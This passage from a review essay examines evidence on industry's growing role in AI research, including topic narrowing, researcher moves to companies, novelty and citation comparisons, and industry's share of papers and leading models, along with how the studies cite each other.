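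The estimates for individual organizations are more informative. Google and Microsoft studied some of the narrowest ranges of topics for their size, followed by elite American universities such as MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Smaller universities did most to keep the field diverse. The main divide may therefore separate a few large technology companies and their closest academic partners from the rest of the field. Elite universities write more papers with companies than other universities do. They may have adopted the companies' interests through this work, or both may simply have chosen the most competitive topics.

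### Whether companies steer other researchers

Klinger and colleagues used citations to gauge companies' influence on the rest of the field. Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. After they controlled for year and number of institutions, company papers still got about 2.5 times as many citations. Controlling for topic as well reduced this to about 2.1 times, so most of the advantage does not come from working on popular subjects.

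Färber and Tampakis criticize this kind of comparison, naming Klinger and colleagues among others, because averages and medians describe citations poorly when a few papers get thousands and most get almost none. In this case the median was one citation for company papers and zero for the rest, so the typical company paper had only slightly more influence than the typical academic one. New papers have also had less time to collect citations, which matters when most of the sample is recent. But Färber and Tampakis used a wider set of indicators and still found that company papers get more citations, so their criticism casts more doubt on the size of the advantage than on whether it exists.

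It is harder to tell who cites company papers. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues found in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) that company teams disproportionately cite other company teams, while academics cite both more evenly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports that papers funded by large technology companies are also more insular in what they cite. Some citations to company papers therefore reflect attention within industry and are weak evidence of what universities choose to study.

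Timing is better evidence of influence. Hagendorff and Meding also tracked trending terms such as "adversarial" and "reinforcement," and found that academic researchers took them up in their papers roughly two years after company researchers did. Academics may have been following companies' lead. Or they may have reached the same topics independently, but later because they had to wait for grants and computers.

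### Whether moving to a company changes what people study

The 2021 preprint found that deep-learning researchers were more likely than others to leave for industry. That alone would make company research look narrow, even if researchers didn't narrow their interests after joining.

Suppose universities employ 50 deep-learning researchers and 50 others. Ten of the deep-learning researchers and two of the others move to companies, and everyone keeps working on the same subjects. Deep learning now makes up 83% of company research and 45% of university research. Company research looks much narrower than university research, even though the mix of subjects across the whole field has not changed.

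The moves would narrow the field only in combination with another change, such as researchers changing subjects after they move or universities replacing them with people who work on whatever companies are hiring for. Klinger and colleagues leave open how much the flow of people from universities to companies contributes to narrowing. A difference-in-differences comparison of the topics studied by researchers who move would help settle this.

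Jurowetzki and his co-authors made that kind of comparison for novelty in 2025 and found a decline. This makes narrowing more plausible but doesn't measure it, because novelty is a property of each paper rather than of the diversity of a collection. A thousand papers could each combine ideas in an unusual way and still all be about image recognition.

### Novelty in company and university papers

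Liang and colleagues compared the novelty of AI conference papers by academic, company and mixed teams from 1995 to 2020. They gave each paper a novelty score based on its references. In 2020, the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times that for company teams. About four-fifths of the gap remained after they controlled for team size, seniority, subfield and year.

Companies did better on impact. Among papers published in 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be in the most cited 10%. With the controls, company papers received about 20% more citations than academic papers within three years. Companies also produced most of the record-setting language and vision models of 2022, with 25 from company teams and two from academic teams.

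Papers by mixed teams of academic and company researchers mostly resembled the work of whichever group led them. Those with academics as first and last authors were more novel and less cited than those with company researchers in both positions. This could be because universities and companies have different research cultures, or because different kinds of people choose to work in each. Liang and colleagues did not account for researchers who had moved between the two.

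Company papers also scored 42% higher than academic papers on disruption, while Jurowetzki and his co-authors found that disruption declined among people who moved. These findings can both be true because Liang and colleagues compared different teams, whereas the 2025 article followed individuals. A few company papers that introduced new kinds of neural network and made earlier ones obsolete could raise the industry average, but most of the individuals in the 2025 article never wrote such a paper.

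*The field factor* (Shokhand, Kaushik and Mukherjee, 2026) looked beyond AI, at 11.1 million journal papers published from 2000 to 2014 in 1,639 fields of science, technology and medicine. It classed only 4% of them as novel, meaning that they cited two well-regarded journals that nobody had cited together in the previous 20 years, and that later papers reused the combination.

Papers in fields with more industry publishing were more likely to be novel. When a field's share of papers with a company author was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a paper was novel were 47% higher. The increase was 59% for papers written entirely by academics and only about 2% for papers written entirely by company researchers. Companies may bring practical problems into a field that academics then solve in new ways. They may also be drawn to fields where academics are already having new ideas. The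 study compares different fields, so it doesn't test what happens when companies enter one.

However, the new combinations in these fields were less far-reaching. For each standard deviation increase in industry publishing, the most distant pair of journals that a novel paper brought together was about 2.6% closer. The effect is small, but its direction is consistent with Klinger and colleagues' argument.

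Shokhand and colleagues' study is weak evidence about AI. AI was one of its 1,639 fields, and about 15% of AI papers had company authors in 2012. The data end in 2014, before much of the hiring that prompted the privatization papers. The study also included only journal articles, while AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, so it leaves out most of the work that Liang and colleagues studied.

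## How far does industry dominate AI research, and how has the privatization work been cited?

Companies write a minority of AI papers but build nearly all of the leading models, so how far they dominate AI research depends on what we count. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson made the best-known case that industry dominates the field in a 2023 *Science* article, "The growing influence of industry in AI research," and cited the 2021 privatization preprint in support. Other researchers and policy writers have since cited Jurowetzki's two papers for similar purposes, sometimes inaccurately.

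### From resources to results

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that companies lead in AI research results because they control the main inputs to modern AI research (data, skilled people and computing power). Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a follow-up to the *Science* article, repeats most of its figures and adds policy proposals.

The evidence on data is the thinnest. The main example, the roughly 100 billion messages a day that WhatsApp users sent in 2020, is a poor example of training data because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. The general point that companies collect data as a by-product of serving customers is still sound.

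The evidence on hiring is stronger. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020. In the life sciences, companies recruited 30 to 40% of new PhDs over the same period. Companies' hiring of AI faculty also grew eightfold from 2006, much faster than the number of computer science faculty.

To compare computing power, Ahmed and his colleagues looked at the size of image-recognition models, measured by the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training. In 2021, industry's models were 29 times as large as academic ones on average. Figures from Canada's national research computing service suggest that academics face a real shortage of computing power and don't simply prefer smaller models. Academic demand for the chips used in AI had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the service could meet only 20%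 of it in recent years.

Ahmed and his colleagues attribute these advantages to money. US government agencies outside defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research funding, because it covers only one government but companies everywhere, and much of the companies' money presumably went on products. But the gap is huge on any reasonable accounting, and company spending has kept growing. In a *Nature* comment, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) put the 2025 AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone at $380 billion.

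The share of papers at ten leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the ten largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Both model figures are three-year averages, so each is based on only about 30 models.

The 96% figure is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. Ahmed and his colleagues use model size as a proxy for both computing power, an input, and capability, a result. They defend this by arguing that larger models tend to perform better. Even so, saying that companies build the largest models comes close to repeating that they have the most computing power.

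Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, provide a more independent check. On 20 benchmarks covering tasks such as translation and object detection, companies had the leading model, either alone or with universities, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 on. Brookings puts the figure at 26% for 2013, so much of the change probably came in the few years when deep learning was taking over.

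### What has changed since 2021

The share of new AI PhDs who join companies peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The number who joined companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. These figures are comparable with those in the *Science* article because both sets come from the Computing Research Association.

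In the same counts, most of the earlier rise happened sooner than the *Science* article might suggest. About 49% of new AI PhDs joined companies in 2010 and 66% in 2012, before most of the corporate competition for deep-learning researchers. The numbers are small, though (154 people in 2012), and the share fell to 56% in 2013.

Stanford HAI argues that the recent fall challenges the idea of a brain drain, but the fall is evidence only about first jobs. Someone who became a postdoc in 2024 can still join Google in 2027, and the privatization papers are mostly about such later moves.

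Companies still produce nearly all of the best-known models. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 "notable" models of 2025, or 91.6%, to industry alone. Five more came from companies and universities together, and one came from academia alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95.

The 91.6% and the earlier 96% count different things, so they don't show that industry's share has fallen. The research group Epoch AI chooses notable models for their performance, historical importance or citations, whatever their size. It also keeps adding models to past years. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the chapter, reports 59 notable US models in 2025, while the PDF reports 50. The 91.6% comes from the PDF, which uses the list as it stood on February 12, 2026.

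The original measure is now hard to update because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts of several of their largest models. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training, and industry models also rank highest on that measure.

Industry produced only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 68.1% for academia and 12.4% for government institutions. Industry's share was about a quarter in the United States and 18% in China. These figures exclude papers with unknown affiliations, and there may be many of them. In the same data, 39% of the 2024 papers could not be matched to a country, usually because the author's institution was missing.

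Industry's share of the most influential papers seems to have fallen. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 and six of the 100 from 2024. The count of six must leave out some papers with company authors, because Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Companies may be publishing less of their best work, or more of it with universities. The 2024 list may also change as citations accumulate.

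| What is counted | Period | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI publications with a known affiliation | 2024 | 11.5% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, without joint papers | 2024 | 6% |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with any industry co-author | 2020 | 38% |
| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2024 | 65% |
| Notable models, without joint models | 2025 | 91.6% |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks, with joint models | From 2020 | 91% |
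| Ten largest models, three-year average | 2021 | 96% |

### Why the preprint and the *Science* article don't conflict

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki and his co-authors described companies as "very far from dominant." They meant the overall volume of papers, so this doesn't contradict the *Science* article. The description was accurate by that measure and still is. Klinger and colleagues also put companies' share of participation in AI research at under 20%.

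Part of the remaining gap comes from how each study treats joint work. The *Science* article counts a conference paper as industry's if one author works at a company, even if all the others are professors. Counting only papers written entirely inside companies would give a lower figure. Leading conferences are also more selective than the field as a whole, and the large technology companies are most active there.

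Both kinds of count are valid, but they measure different things. The share of all papers shows who does most of the public research, while the share of leading models shows who decides how the most capable systems are built and who can study them from the inside. "Dominance" fairly describes industry's position in leading models but not in public research, so quoting the 96% as industry's share of AI research is a serious mistake.

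### How much public research is enough

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want public institutions to be able to audit companies' models or build alternatives designed for the public interest. They do not want universities to regain any particular share of AI research. This is a sensible target, but it makes most of their own statistics less relevant. Universities could write 90% of AI papers and still be unable to examine a commercial model, and the few models they build each year could be all the alternatives the public needs.

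Some evidence suggests that alternatives to industry's models don't require matching its resources. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, a commercial model with nearly 90 times as many parameters. Sanders and Schneier point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with open data as well as open code. Its developers aimed for trustworthy use in business and government and did not try to match the leading commercial systems.

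Auditing is a harder problem, because more money would not give outside researchers access to how a model was trained. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about equal in size. A well-funded university laboratory could test a model released without its training code, but it could not check how the company had trained it.

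Jurowetzki and his co-authors also call for more public investment in AI research. The two proposals would both pay for researchers and computers outside companies, but they imply different tests of success. If the worry is that knowledge is becoming private, it matters how many researchers leave and what they stop publishing. But most could leave without much harm to oversight, as long as enough skilled people remained to check the companies' work.

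For computing power, Brookings supports the National AI Research Resource, a proposed US service that would give academics computers and data. The planned budget was $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, roughly a thousandth of what the four companies spent in 2025. It might pay for audits and modest models, but it would not let universities compete at the frontier. Brookings also discloses that funders of the MIT project behind the work include Microsoft and IBM. Both companies sell cloud computing, so they could gain from public spending on it.

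The proposals for keeping researchers differ more sharply. Brookings recommends extra money for top academics, modeled on the Canada Research Chairs, which pay competitive salaries to selected researchers. Sanders and Schneier instead want universities to raise pay for graduate students and postdocs, limit it for star professors, and compete by offering intellectual freedom. They cite evidence that people accept salaries about 20% lower for industry research jobs that allow publication than for those that forbid it.

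That discount is substantial, but it is small compared with the gap in the census data at the top of the pay scale. Freedom to publish probably won't keep many people with offers at that level in universities. It could still persuade some of the much larger group with less extreme offers to stay, and raising stipends would help universities keep the students who might replace those who leave.

### How others have used the privatization papers

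In their *Science* article, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cite the 2021 preprint for a single sentence, which says that universities are struggling to keep talent as PhD students and faculty leave. The preprint partly supports this. Jurowetzki and his co-authors found a growing net flow into industry, but their five-year rule excludes most people who join a company straight after a doctorate. For that group, the *Science* article's own PhD figures are better evidence. Brookings repeats the sentence without citing the preprint.

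The *Science* article relies on Klinger and colleagues for the claim that companies steer research toward deep learning and away from health and ethics. The claim matches the difference in topics that Klinger and colleagues measured, but they did not show that companies caused it.

The OECD essay on narrowing cites the preprint for the claims that company investment draws researchers out of academia and that commercial demand for AI graduates is at a record high. The first claim is close to what Jurowetzki and his co-authors measured, although they tracked people, not investment, and they did not measure demand for graduates.

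Two research papers from the earlier sections also cite the preprint for more than it shows. The study of papers funded by large technology companies misstates the preprint's figure for moves out of leading institutions, and Färber and Tampakis choose one of several possible explanations for the jump in citations.

The most prominent use of the 2025 article is in Sanders and Schneier's *Nature* comment. They report that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as researchers ten years into their careers with average citations. They correctly attribute this figure to a model, but a reader could easily think it applies to young researchers in general.

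The number compares two profiles that differ in both age and citations, and in many statistical models the effects of those differences multiply. If being younger made a move ten times as likely, and being among the most cited did the same, the combined ratio would be 100. (The two tenfold effects are invented; the comment gives only the combined ratio.) Estimates for unusual profiles also depend heavily on the form of the model, because few real people fit them.

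A researcher can also be many times more likely to leave than another and still be unlikely to leave. If a typical veteran had a 0.05% chance of moving in a given year, the young star would have a 5% chance. Broader groups differ much less. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that academic AI researchers under 40 left at about twice the overall rate in 2021.

Timing is a bigger problem than arithmetic in Sanders and Schneier's use of the figure. They introduce it while discussing concern about a brain drain since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The draft of the 2025 article covers papers only up to 2021, so the result can't show that departures increased after ChatGPT, though it may well hold for later years.

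Citation counts add little to this record. The PhilArchive entry for *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, created in February 2025, lists no citations, but the *Nature* comment cites the article, so the count is incomplete or out of date. Wu and colleagues also include the article in their inventory of studies on disruption. They use it more carefully than most because they record its sample and its findings separately.

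### How independent the studies are

Klinger and colleagues cite "The privatisation of AI research" (Hain et al. 2020), which is almost certainly an earlier version of the 2021 preprint, so we should count the two as one study. They have the same four authors and nearly the same title. Nesta's code repository for the joint project with Aalborg also uses the 2020 work's shorter title, and it describes the same database and period (2000 to 2020) as the preprint.

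Klinger and colleagues cite the privatization preprint to support several points, including that companies publish openly partly to attract talent. The career moves in the preprint are consistent with that idea but provide little evidence about motives. Miserocchi and colleagues later provided more direct evidence that publications help companies find people to hire.

Some of these sources also share authors. Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos co-wrote both the privatization preprint and the narrowing study, and Jurowetzki and Hain co-wrote both the preprint and the 2025 article. When the narrowing study cites the preprint, two of its three authors are therefore citing their own work. The *Science* article cites both the preprint and the narrowing study, and Brookings draws on the *Science* article. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but these four sources are less independent than they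 seem.

The preprint and the narrowing study also both took affiliations from Microsoft Academic Graph, so an error in how that database recorded employers could affect both. For example, it listed DeepMind's papers under Google, which Klinger and colleagues had to correct. The 2025 article and the AI Index's publication figures both use the database's successor, OpenAlex, so they could share its gaps.

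Even the updated figures on industry dominance are less independent of the *Science* article than they appear. The PhD numbers come from the same association as the article's. The article's data on large models came from Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom went on to build Epoch AI, the AI Index's source for notable models. These shared sources make the trends easier to compare, but they also mean that the AI Index extends the earlier evidence without checking it.

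The census study and the conference study by Miserocchi and colleagues are much better checks on the privatization papers' findings about the movement of researchers, because they have different authors and do not infer people's jobs from the affiliations listed on papers. Gofman and Jin's work on departing professors is also separate from the privatization papers.
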